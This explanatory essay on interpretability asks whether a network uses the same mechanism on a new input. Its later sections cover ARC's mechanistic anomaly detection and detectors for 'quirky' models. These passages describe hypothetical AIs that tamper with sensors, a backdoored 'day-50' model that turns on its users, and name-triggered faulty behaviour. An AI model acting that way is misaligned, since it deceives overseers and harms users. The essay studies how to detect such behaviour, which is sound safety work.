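If mechanisms depend on arbitrary choices in the method, they are a poor standard for deciding whether a network has done something new. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one such choice, the number of subcomponents allowed, mattered little. They varied it from half to four times the original number, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents came into use, counted differently from the 9,972. By contrast, with imitation networks like the one used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number allowed. The any-combination test explains the difference, because extra copies of a subcomponent would together produce too large an output whenever an ablation left several in place.

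A stable number doesn't prove that the four runs found the same subcomponents. The definition doesn't guarantee a single best split, so runs with different random seeds could in principle find different splits.

The penalties matter more. In the three-component example, lowering α from 8 to 1 turned three mechanisms into one. Braun and colleagues accept this and describe α as setting the resolution of the decomposition. They also acknowledge that their measure of simplicity depends on the network's layout, since the same computation can have a higher rank when spread over two layers. Bushnaq and colleagues call their penalties stand-ins for a general measure of simplicity that nobody has found yet.

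The description length also leaves out the rules for when each mechanism applies. Those rules are inside a second transformer, trained to predict which subcomponents the language model needs. Going by their listed dimensions, this transformer's layers contain about 400 million weights, which makes it six times the size of the model it helps to explain.

Researchers must also choose how many steps the adversary should search for. After 20 steps, the ablated model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means identical. After 320 steps, the difference was 40.2, even though the adversary could weaken only subcomponents that were supposedly unimportant.

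Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but argue that complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose 100 idle mechanisms each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random. Their total is typically around 0.1, but an adversary that removes all the negative ones raises it to about 0.5. The researchers still want to count these mechanisms as idle, so they make the adversary use the same ablations on a whole batch of inputs, which prevents it from exploiting the noise on one input. They also suggest judging robustness by the ablations that people would realistically perform. This is sensible for editing a model, but it means that whether a network "needs" a component depends partly on how someone plans to use the result.

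### When the data leave something out

The choice of data can change the components themselves. Suppose the tiny network's training inputs had been only (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that a and b always appeared together. One component that responds to a + b and writes (1, 2) would then replace both A and B. The rest of their weights would form a leftover component that responds to a − b and writes (1, −2), and it would be inactive on every training input. On the new input (1, 0, 0), the shared component contributes (1, 2) and the leftover contributes (1, −2), which add up to the right answer, (2, 0). The network would therefore handle this input using a component that was never active on the training data. If the data had included a and b separately, the same network would have handled the same input with component A, which was already active in training.

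So an unseen input can need a component that looked idle, and the reason may be a gap in the data rather than anything unusual in the network. The decomposition may also fail to separate a mechanism that the network never uses on that data, because nothing in the method pushes it to. In the language model, such a mechanism could remain in the small difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents, and the method always treats that difference as unimportant.

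Christensen and Smith encountered a more serious version of this problem when they decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. With so little data, most of the model is unused, and the decomposition can build a new, simpler mechanism out of the unused parts. It then gives the right answers without describing the original model. Larger datasets make this harder, because the invented parts would disrupt the model's outputs on other inputs. Instead of adding data, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time, so that an invented mechanism couldn't depend on the other layers also being replaced.

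With this change, they found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing two of them in the original model made "basketball" much less likely, and suppressing another did the same for "golf". In both cases, the other sentence was little affected. This is good evidence that those three subcomponents matter in GPT-2, but it doesn't show that the other 93 do.

### Old components in a new algorithm

Even a perfect list of components wouldn't be enough to determine whether a network is doing something new. There are about 10⁴³² ways to choose 205 subcomponents out of 9,972, so exact repeats are probably rare in ordinary text. If every new combination counted as a new mechanism, nearly every input would use a new mechanism, and we would face Xu's puzzle again.

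The standard may be too lenient if it counts only new components. For example, suppose a looped transformer has only ever answered questions about single facts. If its second pass could use the output of its first, it could go from the song "Imagine" to Lennon and then from Lennon to Liverpool using only the components that look up single facts. The standard would miss this change, although a two-step lookup is a different algorithm from a one-step lookup.

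The any-combination test gives a partial answer. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that if one set of components explains a first input and another set explains a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Researchers can therefore combine explanations of inputs they have already studied, but the test doesn't show what the combined components will do on a third input that needs some from each set.

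To do that, they would have to know how components affect one another. In the tiny network, the contributions of A and C add up, but in a language model, one component's output can determine whether another has any effect. When the model has to close an angle bracket, for example, information that the second layer carries forward from the opening bracket helps trigger a query in the third layer, which looks for the opening bracket again. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the strength of such links on single prompts but acknowledge that these measurements don't give the rule by which one component affects the next. Without those rules, researchers can't tell from a list of familiar components whether the model is processing a new sentence in its usual way or using a new procedure.

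## Small networks with several correct explanations

Even a complete list of the components at work in a network can leave its algorithm open. Philosophers know a more general version of this problem. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. In 1982, Saul Kripke imagined a sceptic who replies that you should have said 5, because in all your past sums the word "plus" meant quus:

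x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

All your past sums fit both rules. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

Barman and colleagues, who apply Kripke's argument to language models, argue that if you say you were already disposed to answer 125, you still have to show that your disposition was for plus and not for quus. Kripke's own solution was that a community determines which answers count as right by correcting people who go wrong. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) also appeals to the social norms of language. Neither solution describes what happens inside a person when they add.

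### Plus and quus inside a network

A trained network gives us more evidence than a record of past sums would. If the weights are fixed and there is no randomness, they determine the output for every input the network can take, so a plus network and a quus network must have different weights even if they agree on every training sum. We can run the network on 68 + 57 to see which answer it gives. We can also search it for a part that checks whether a number is 57 or more, like the date check in the day-50 model.

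Full access to a network's weights doesn't always settle which function it computes. The weights fit addition no better than a rule that differs from addition only on numbers too long for the network to read. Errors raise a similar problem. The adders that Claude Code wrote into Qwen2.5 can give wrong sums when too many columns in a row add up to 9. We could say that they add but sometimes fail, or that they perfectly compute a slightly different function. The weights fit both descriptions, so we need an outside standard, such as what the designer wanted, to call the wrong sums mistakes.

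Several descriptions of the steps between input and output can also fit the same weights. This is the most serious difficulty for Mark Xu's question, because two inputs may share a mechanism under one description but not another.

Barman and colleagues study only models' behaviour. They argue that a higher score on new questions can't establish that a model has learned a rule, since any test set is also a finite sample. They propose testing for recursion and abstraction, two abilities that rule-following requires. They tested recursion with the written addition procedure. Abstraction means replacing particular numbers with variables.

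The abstraction test used 214 pairs of school maths problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the formula (a − b − c)d, then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is 205 × 17 = $3,485.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B were almost equally good at solving the second problem directly, at 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. With numbers on a much larger scale, these scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. On the 191 problems for which Qwen3-32B had written the correct formula, its correct answers fell from 181 to 90.

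So a model can state a rule and still fail to apply it. But larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder, and the test doesn't show whether the model stopped using its formula or made a mistake in the multiplication.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, to find out how many explanations fit a network when researchers can see all of it. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

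They searched in two ways. In the first, they ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for readings of each circuit. A reading gives every neuron a cut-off, which turns its activation into 0 or 1, and a logic gate that produces this value from the neurons before it. In the second search, they started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values, testing each candidate by intervention. Neither search gave a unique answer:

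| What might have been unique | What they found |
|---|---|
| **The circuit** | 85 circuits compute XOR perfectly |
| **The reading of a circuit** | About 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total |
| **The algorithm** | Both of the algorithms they tried fit perfectly |
| **The location of an algorithm** | 159 perfect locations for the two algorithms together |

For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, and the list reveals where some of the ambiguity comes from. Call the two neurons just before the output X and Y. In several of the readings, they take these values:

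| Inputs | X | Y with a cut-off of 0.777 | Y with a cut-off of 0.987 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 and 0** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **0 and 1, or 1 and 0** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **1 and 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the lower cut-off, Y means "not both", while with the higher one, Y already holds the answer. In the second case, the output neuron could be copying Y, or it could be ignoring Y and reversing X. These two explanations would predict different outputs only if X and Y were both 0 or both 1, which never happens when the network runs normally. Plus and quus similarly agree on every case that has come up.

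Here, though, a researcher can create the missing case by forcing X and Y to the same value and watching the output. This would probably rule out some interpretations, which Méloux and colleagues had checked only against ordinary runs. But interventions leave some ambiguity. In the second search, which uses them, four of the 56 possible formulas for XOR fit this network perfectly.

The explanations disagree less than the totals suggest. Two of the four formulas amount to "at least one, but not both" and "neither both nor none", which most people would consider the same idea. Circuits are also counted separately when they differ only by one unnecessary connection. Still, Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest or smallest explanation left more than one.

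Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of possible locations for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

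### A worked interchange test

The interventions in the second search come from the theory of causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this theory to define what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm. They require a mapping τ from the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables, and a mapping ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

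τ(Run(network after intervention i)) = Run(algorithm after intervention ω(i))

Changing the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

A simplified version of their example shows how this works. The input is four bits, a, b, c and d. The algorithm checks whether a = b and whether c = d, then answers yes if the two checks agree. The network's first layer has four units, each of which outputs 0 if its total is negative:

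- h₁ = a − b and h₂ = b − a
- h₃ = c − d and h₄ = d − c

The rest of the network compares h₁ + h₂ with h₃ + h₄ and answers yes if the two sums are equal. In the proposed mapping, h₁ and h₂ together represent the result of the first check, which is true when both are 0.

The answer is no for both 1110, where only the first pair matches, and 0100, where only the second pair does. Replacing the result of the first check on 1110 with its result on 0100 makes both checks false. They then agree, so the answer should change to yes.

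In the network, the first layer is (0, 0, 1, 0) for 1110 and (0, 1, 0, 0) for 0100. Copying h₁ and h₂ from the second run into the first gives (0, 1, 1, 0). Both sums are now 1, so the network outputs yes, as predicted. Repeating this for all 256 ordered pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps where the network and the algorithm have the same output.

The test can reject an algorithm that checks whether a = c and whether b = d, then compares the results. Ordinary runs can't reject it, because it gives the right answer for all 16 inputs. Suppose h₁ and h₂ held the result of the first check. Since a = c in both 1110 and 0100, the swap should change nothing, but it changes the answer to yes. No other choice of first-layer units could hold that result either, because all four units are 0 for both 0000 and 1100, and a = c only in 0000.

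### Mappings that fit anything

In this example, each variable corresponds to particular units. Real networks often spread information across many units, so researchers allow more flexible mappings. They convert a layer's activations into the same number of new values without losing information, swap some of the new values, and convert the result back.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on this conversion, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it, under these assumptions:

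- The possible inputs can be listed, as text strings can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption matters because, if every input leaves a distinct pattern in a layer, a flexible mapping can identify the input from the pattern, look up what the algorithm would do after a swap, and produce activations that lead to that output. The mapping then performs the computation that the researchers meant to find in the network. The theorem doesn't cover the four-bit network, because its first layer doesn't distinguish 00 from 11.

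Philosophers faced a similar problem decades earlier. According to Geiger and colleagues, early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping connects their states. Critics argued that this condition was far too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers responded that the system's separate parts must also have the right causal relations. Causal abstraction makes that requirement more precise, but Sutter and colleagues show that even this version can be too easy to satisfy.

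Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They tested an algorithm for the John-and-Mary task whose one intermediate step determines the order in which the names appear. With a flexible enough mapping, this algorithm fit untrained Pythia models with 100% interchange accuracy. In Pythia-410M, an eight-layer mapping fit almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Simpler mappings fit well only later in training, and a linear mapping came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

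Researchers could therefore allow only linear mappings, which rotate the activations but can't bend them. This makes the test harder to pass, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which is one of the things they want to find out. Even linear mappings were sometimes more accurate on the task than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task.

Another restriction is to keep the parts of a representation separate. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives an example with two bits, x₁ and x₂, that stand for two concepts. Storing y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂ instead loses no information, but neither new bit holds the first concept by itself, so setting x₁ to 0 now means setting y₁ to the value of y₂.

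Zaghw and colleagues proved that only one kind of conversion is certain to preserve every abstraction built on a given set of blocks. It can recode the values within each block and then move them to new positions, but it can't mix values from different blocks. This rules out many of the conversions that Sutter and colleagues' theorem allows. The proof takes the blocks as given, so researchers still have to decide how to divide a trained network into blocks.

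The most useful restriction for Xu's question is to test the mapping on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues fitted a mapping on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with another set. A mapping that has only memorized the answers for particular names can't be expected to work on others. If a mapping works on new names without refitting, that is evidence that the network treats the old and new names alike.

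### Comparing networks without explaining them

Sun and Toneva avoid having to choose an explanation. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they developed a procedure called Congruity, which works with samples.

Each round of the procedure starts with two models and makes a variant of each by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether each model's internal values are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. The better a linear map can turn one set of values into the other, the closer they are. Each model should almost always be closer to its own variant if the two models work differently, but only about half the time if they work the same way.

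With n rounds there are 2n comparisons. If s of them favour the model's own variant, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

After 100 rounds, for example, the score is 0 if all 200 comparisons favour the model's own variant, 0.5 if 150 do and 1 if 100 do.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on their 600 permutation detectors, which are versions of six hand-written solutions. Four of the solutions sort the list. One of these then checks that neighbouring numbers always differ by the same amount, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two solutions use counting. One of them replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list, so repeated numbers get equal counts.

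Networks with the same solution had high scores. The four sorting solutions averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting solutions. The procedure therefore detected both the individual solutions and the broader similarity between those that sort. The networks ranged from two to six layers and from 32 to 2,048 dimensions, so the procedure wasn't just matching networks of the same size. But Sun and Toneva had trained the networks to pass interchange tests for the hand-written solutions, so what we know about which solution each network uses depends on those tests.

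They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the John-and-Mary task. Earlier studies had found one circuit across sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across sizes of Pythia. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models from one family also share much of their design and training, which could make their internal values similar even without a shared circuit. Two of the smaller Pythia models also resembled particular GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

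Xu's question concerns two inputs to one network. Sun and Toneva partly addressed it by comparing GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction with its labelling of parts of speech. The score for this comparison was 0.48 for tokens in general and higher for closing brackets, closing quotation marks and sentence-ending punctuation, which they expected to depend mostly on grammar.

Comparing two individual inputs would be harder. A linear map can match almost any one pattern of activations to another, so researchers would need to compare groups of similar inputs instead. For 36 + 59 and the *Polymer* citation, they could collect many sums and many citations, then pair those that require the same addition. They would also need to find parts of the model that don't matter for either group, since a part that is not used for sums might be needed to read citations. Choosing the groups requires judging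 which inputs the model treats alike, and a poor choice could put inputs that use two different mechanisms in the same group.

### What would make two mechanisms the same?

A network's weights and all the activations they produce are one complete description of it. The activations rarely match exactly on two inputs, so we have to leave out detail to group inputs, and the network doesn't determine which details to leave out. It is still possible that every network has one true mechanism, and that several explanations fit only because our tests are too weak. The readings of X and Y give this view some support, because a further experiment could eliminate some of them. Researchers often write as if the view were true, and Méloux and colleagues collected published examples that refer to "the circuit" for a task.

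Sun and Toneva argue instead that whether two models count as the same depends on the level of description. They prove that if any level is allowed, two models with the same outputs are always equivalent, because we can describe both as a single step from input to output. In their procedure, the level depends on which changes the researchers make to produce the variants. Their view fits the dispute over clocks and pizzas, which share a strategy but may differ in how they multiply.

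Once researchers fix the level, experiments can give a definite answer about whether two mechanisms are the same, so sameness isn't just a matter of taste. In the four-bit network, for example, the first layer compares a with b, not with c. Researchers should state the level beforehand, because otherwise they could choose it after seeing the results.

A more practical view is that any explanation is good enough if it correctly predicts what interventions will do. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and compare it to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two explanations predict the same result for every intervention we care about, it may not matter which one we use.

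The difficulty is deciding which interventions and inputs to include. The flexible mappings of Sutter and colleagues predicted the effects of interventions very well on familiar names but failed on new ones. Likewise, "this network computes plus" and "this network computes quus" lead to the same predictions as long as every number in the experiment, including those researchers copy in from other runs, is below 57.

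For Xu's question, the practical view works best with a fixed level of description. Researchers can fit an explanation to inputs like those in training, then use it unchanged to predict the effects of interventions on a new input. Correct predictions would be good evidence that the network uses the same mechanism at that level, even if other explanations also fit. Wrong predictions would be harder to interpret, because the network might have changed its mechanism or the explanation might have been wrong from the start.

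## Judging one new input: is the model doing what it did before?

Researchers can use an explanation of a network's usual behaviour as a safety check by testing whether the explanation still holds on a single new input. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described this idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), based on joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

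Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model is producing its output in the usual way. Researchers choose a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves well and find an explanation for that behaviour. When a new input leads to the same behaviour, they check whether the explanation still accounts for it. The result depends on how the model handles the input, however strange or ordinary the input looks.

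ARC's standard example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. On the trusted set, it predicts pictures of a diamond because a diamond is in the vault. The explanation is roughly that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so the picture stays the same from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the model still predicts the same picture, but the explanation no longer applies because the original atoms are gone. The diamond stands for anything important that sensors could misreport, such as whether people are alive and well.

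Nobody expects to prove that a large model will predict stable diamonds, so ARC is looking for a weaker kind of explanation, called a heuristic argument. It starts from a simple assumption, often that two quantities are unrelated, which researchers revise if they find a reason to. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* uses the digits of π as an example. Nobody has proved that one digit in ten is a zero, but 1/10 is a sensible estimate unless somebody finds a pattern.

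### Two sensors and one diamond

In the 2023 interview with Filan, Xu added a second sensor, a scale that detects an object of the diamond's weight. In training, the camera is "on" (it shows a diamond) half the time, and so is the scale. If the two were independent, both would be on at once a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). They are on together half the time because the same diamond sets off both. A heuristic argument that starts with 25% has to include this common cause to reach 50%.

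Sensors can also misfire. Suppose each sensor independently misfires on 1% of the occasions when the vault is empty. On average, a million training cases would then look like this:

| What happens | Cases | Camera | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The diamond is there** | 500,000 | On | On |
| **Only the camera misfires** | 4,950 | On | Off |
| **Only the scale misfires** | 4,950 | Off | On |
| **Both misfire** | 50 | On | On |
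| **Neither misfires** | 490,050 | Off | Off |

Both sensors are on in 500,050 cases, and the diamond is the reason in all but 50 of them. An explanation that leaves out the possibility of both sensors misfiring together would therefore be wrong in only 50 cases out of a million. It would account for 99.98% of the variance in whether both sensors are on, which is more than the 99.9% that Xu's example required.

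This explanation fails completely on a new input where both sensors misfire. Xu treats this as a warning sign, because what the explanation omits hardly mattered in training but matters a great deal here.

ARC turns this into a general rule. Researchers choose a small number ε, larger than the share of the trusted behaviour that could have come from tampering or other bad causes. They consider every partial explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set. If any of these fails to account for the new case, they treat the case as suspicious. With ε at 0.001, a partial explanation can leave out the double misfires but not the diamond.

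The rule is this cautious because nobody knows in advance which causes are bad. But a partial explanation can leave out a harmless cause if it is rare enough, which leads to false alarms. Christiano gives the extreme case of a behaviour with a billion equally common causes and an ε of one in a billion. Each cause is then rare enough to leave out, so the rule flags every input. He considers such errors manageable, since researchers can choose a smaller ε. They also have to restrict what counts as a partial explanation. If an explanation were allowed to exclude any particular input, the rule would again flag everything.

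### A check that always gave the same result

The day-50 model can turn against its users without a rare coincidence. But the explanation of its good behaviour in training relies on a date check whose result changes on day 50, so developers could flag the input then without knowing what the model was about to do.

Xu therefore suggested flagging anything that was constant in training and then takes a new value, but he immediately noted a drawback, which is that a model trained only on dates before 2023 would trigger the flag when it first saw a date in 2024. Filan added that a new year can affect much of a model's behaviour. He recalled that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, argued with users who insisted that the year was 2023, which no user had said in training.

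The rule treats the two models alike because both are given a date outside the training range. But the day-50 model was harmless only because of the date, while another model may be harmless whatever the year. An explanation of that other model's harmlessness can leave the year out, though an explanation of its exact words probably can't. Researchers should therefore get fewer false alarms if they explain only the behaviour they care about.

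Xu thinks some false alarms are acceptable when new inputs come from the same source as the trusted set. Developers could list every mechanism found across a million trusted cases and flag any input that uses a different one. They would then inspect each flagged case and add harmless mechanisms to the list. He expects about one false alarm per million inputs, because a more common mechanism would probably be on the list already.

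That is reasonable for a single mechanism, but many rare mechanisms together can cause frequent false alarms. Suppose a model has a million harmless mechanisms and uses each on one input in a million. After a million trusted cases, about 37% of the mechanisms would still be missing from the list, so about 37% of new inputs would set off the alarm. Xu's estimate works only if there are few enough mechanisms for the trusted set to include nearly all of them. If every new combination of old components counted as a mechanism, almost every input would cause a false alarm.

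### "For the normal reason, for any reason"

Broader descriptions of mechanisms would reduce the false alarms, but Filan objected that they could also include the behaviour the alarm is meant to catch. He imagined an AI in charge of the Russian military during the 2023 coup attempt, which would have to work out how to deal with a mutiny for the first time. Similarly, a person learning chess has to start thinking about tempo and position. We can say both are reasoning as they always have, but only in a very general sense, and in that sense the day-50 model is also still following its old plan when it turns on its users.

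Xu called this "an extremely valid objection". If a meteor were heading for Earth, he said, people would want an AI to do something unprecedented to deflect it, but they wouldn't want it to start a rebellion while everyone was distracted.

He replies that only part of the causal chain has to be normal. The sensors should show a diamond for the normal reason, which is that a diamond is there, but the diamond can be there for any reason. For example, if the devil challenges the AI to a game of chess for the diamond, the AI can win with moves it never made in training.

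To show how a test could allow this, Xu described a robbery, which never happened in training, and a plan to pull levers that cost $1 each. The first three levers together build a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 turns on one sensor directly, and lever 5 turns on the other.

| Plan | Cost | Why each sensor is on | Why both are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Levers 1, 2 and 3** | $3 | The wall kept the diamond in place | One diamond sets off both |
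| **Levers 4 and 5** | $2 | Each lever turns on its own sensor | Two separate interferences coincide |

A search for the cheapest plan would choose levers 4 and 5. A test that rejected anything new would reject both plans, because training included neither walls nor tampering. Xu and Christiano look for a partial explanation that accounts for 99.9% of the behaviour in training and for each sensor separately on the new input. Of these explanations, they choose the one that explains as little as possible of why both sensors are on together.

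With the wall, the explanation has to include the wall's effect on the diamond to account for either sensor. It also has to include the link from one diamond to both sensors, because it accounts for nearly all the training cases. Together, these imply that both sensors are on, so the plan passes. With levers 4 and 5, the explanation can include each lever's effect on its own sensor but leave out the combination. It then fails to account for both sensors being on, so the test rejects the plan.

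According to Xu, a heuristic argument doesn't have to include every logical consequence of its claims, even one as obvious as both sensors being on when each is on. The arguments ARC had in mind use averages and how quantities vary together. Knowing how often each sensor is on doesn't tell us how often both are on at once.

I think the reply answers an important part of the objection. It gives a reason to accept the wall and the chess game but reject tampering, without requiring a list of approved plans. However, it also changes the test, which now checks only whether the sensors still reflect the outcome in the usual way, not whether the AI reasons as it did in training. The test therefore doesn't show whether Xu's AI journalist writes about a coup with the same mechanism it used for earlier stories.

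The test also depends on how the model represents the world. A fake diamond with the right appearance and weight would set off both sensors. If the model represents fakes separately, the link from the fake to both sensors is new and the test can reject it. But if the model represents only "an object that looks like a diamond and weighs the same", the fake would pass. Christiano expects the many other relationships in the real world would help single out the real diamond, but two sensors may not be enough.

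Filan raised the further problem that if a capable AI wanted both sensors to show a diamond, that desire would be a common cause of both readings. Xu replied that the explanation should include how the AI achieved this, which would involve interfering with each sensor separately, but he found this part confusing. Filan's second problem was that an AI might improve the sensors in harmless ways, for example by keeping the people who watch the cameras healthy and alert. Xu suggested changing the sensors gradually, so that if people added a sixth camera, they could use the first five to check a new trusted set.

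Xu was not confident that any of this would work. In 2023, he thought the most likely outcome was "that we just get nothing".

### Two reasons for passing the same test

The proposal also requires an efficient way to tell a normal reason from an abnormal one. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from late 2022, Christiano looked for a case where telling them apart efficiently might be impossible, and his best candidate was a test for prime numbers.

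To apply the Fermat test to a number n, choose a smaller number a and check whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes. For example, 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. Most other numbers fail for most choices of a. For example, 15 fails for a = 2 because 2¹⁵ leaves remainder 8 when divided by 15.

A few numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a although they aren't prime. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. To see why it passes, we need the fact that a^(p − 1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by a prime p, unless p divides a. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16:

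- a⁵⁶⁰ = (a²)²⁸⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3.
- a⁵⁶⁰ = (a¹⁰)⁵⁶ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11.
- a⁵⁶⁰ = (a¹⁶)³⁵ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 17.

Multiplying by a once more shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder when divided by each of the three primes. If one of the primes divides a, both remainders are 0, so they still match. Therefore a⁵⁶¹ − a is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and so by 561.

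In general, a number n greater than 1 passes for every a exactly when it meets two conditions:

- It is squarefree, which means that no prime divides it more than once.
- For every prime p that divides n, p − 1 divides n − 1.

Christiano mentions only the second condition, but 9 shows why the first is necessary. Its only prime factor is 3, and 2 divides 8, so 9 meets the second condition. It still fails the test, because 2⁹ leaves remainder 8 when divided by 9. A prime meets both conditions because its only prime factor is itself. For 561, the second condition holds because of three separate coincidences.

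In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to sensors showing happy people, primes to people who really are happy, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. Carmichael numbers are so rare that almost every random number that passes does so because it is prime. But if an AI searches for a number that passes and has some property few primes have, it may find a Carmichael number.

Fortunately, the Miller-Rabin test can tell the two apart. For 561, it uses the fact that 560 = 16 × 35. It starts with a³⁵ and squares the result repeatedly. With a = 2, the remainders are:

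| Power | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remainder when divided by 561** | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

The final 1 is consistent with 561 being prime, but the 67 is not. If n is prime and x² leaves remainder 1, then n divides (x − 1)(x + 1), so it must divide one of the two factors. So x must leave remainder 1 or n − 1. Since 67² leaves remainder 1 but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 can't be prime. The test also gives factors of 561, because 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561. The largest factors that 66 and 68 share with 561 are 33 and 17, respectively.

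The example also shows that "mechanism" can mean something other than the steps a system follows. The Fermat test runs the same program on 561 as on 563, which is prime, so a list of the program's active parts wouldn't show the difference. ARC wants to know why the steps lead to a pass. A common way to calculate 2⁵⁶¹ goes through 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰, so the 67 that shows 561 isn't prime is already among the intermediate results, but researchers would have to know that it mattered.

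Prime numbers aren't a real counterexample to the claim that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart, because Miller-Rabin is efficient. Christiano knew of no real counterexample, but he was still sceptical, partly because the claim is so broad. Training might also find something like the Fermat test without finding anything like Miller-Rabin. He saw no obvious way to derive the better test automatically from the weaker one, and mathematicians had no such test until the 1970s.

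If there is no efficient way to distinguish two mechanisms, better interpretability can't provide one. In late 2022, Christiano guessed that there was "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version of the claim, which nobody had yet stated precisely, is true and would be enough to rule out sensor tampering.

### ARC's priorities in 2026

ARC has since focused mostly on finding explanations. In a 2026 post for ARC, Mike Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and calls it "mostly on the back burner". He says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though many colleagues remain optimistic.

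The main plan is now to identify structure in a network as training creates it, then use that structure to estimate how often the network would fail catastrophically. This could reveal a danger that no test had triggered. In an early result, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of a network with random weights without running it. For wide networks, this is more accurate than running the network on a sample of inputs. Trained networks are harder because the method must also account for what they have learned.

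Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that finding explanations at all will probably be the main bottleneck. He says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Detectors for "quirky" language models

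Other researchers have tested simpler detectors that don't need a full explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named a character like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it named one like Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the answer, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The detectors had to learn what was normal from Alice's answers alone and then flag Bob's.

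In an earlier version of the task, a detector could succeed by detecting the name alone. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with the 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. A good detector had to treat unfamiliar names and harder questions as normal but still flag the faulty rule. The extra names usually made detection harder, sometimes much harder, so the earlier detectors had probably relied partly on the names.

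Most of the detectors measured how far a model's internal values were from their usual range on the trusted set. Others used estimates of how much each part of the model affected the answer. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen Bob case a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen Alice case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. These are averages over many detectors for some of the tasks:

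| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Squaring** | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| **Addition** | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| **City populations** | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| **Which hemisphere a city is in** | 0.80 | 0.52 |
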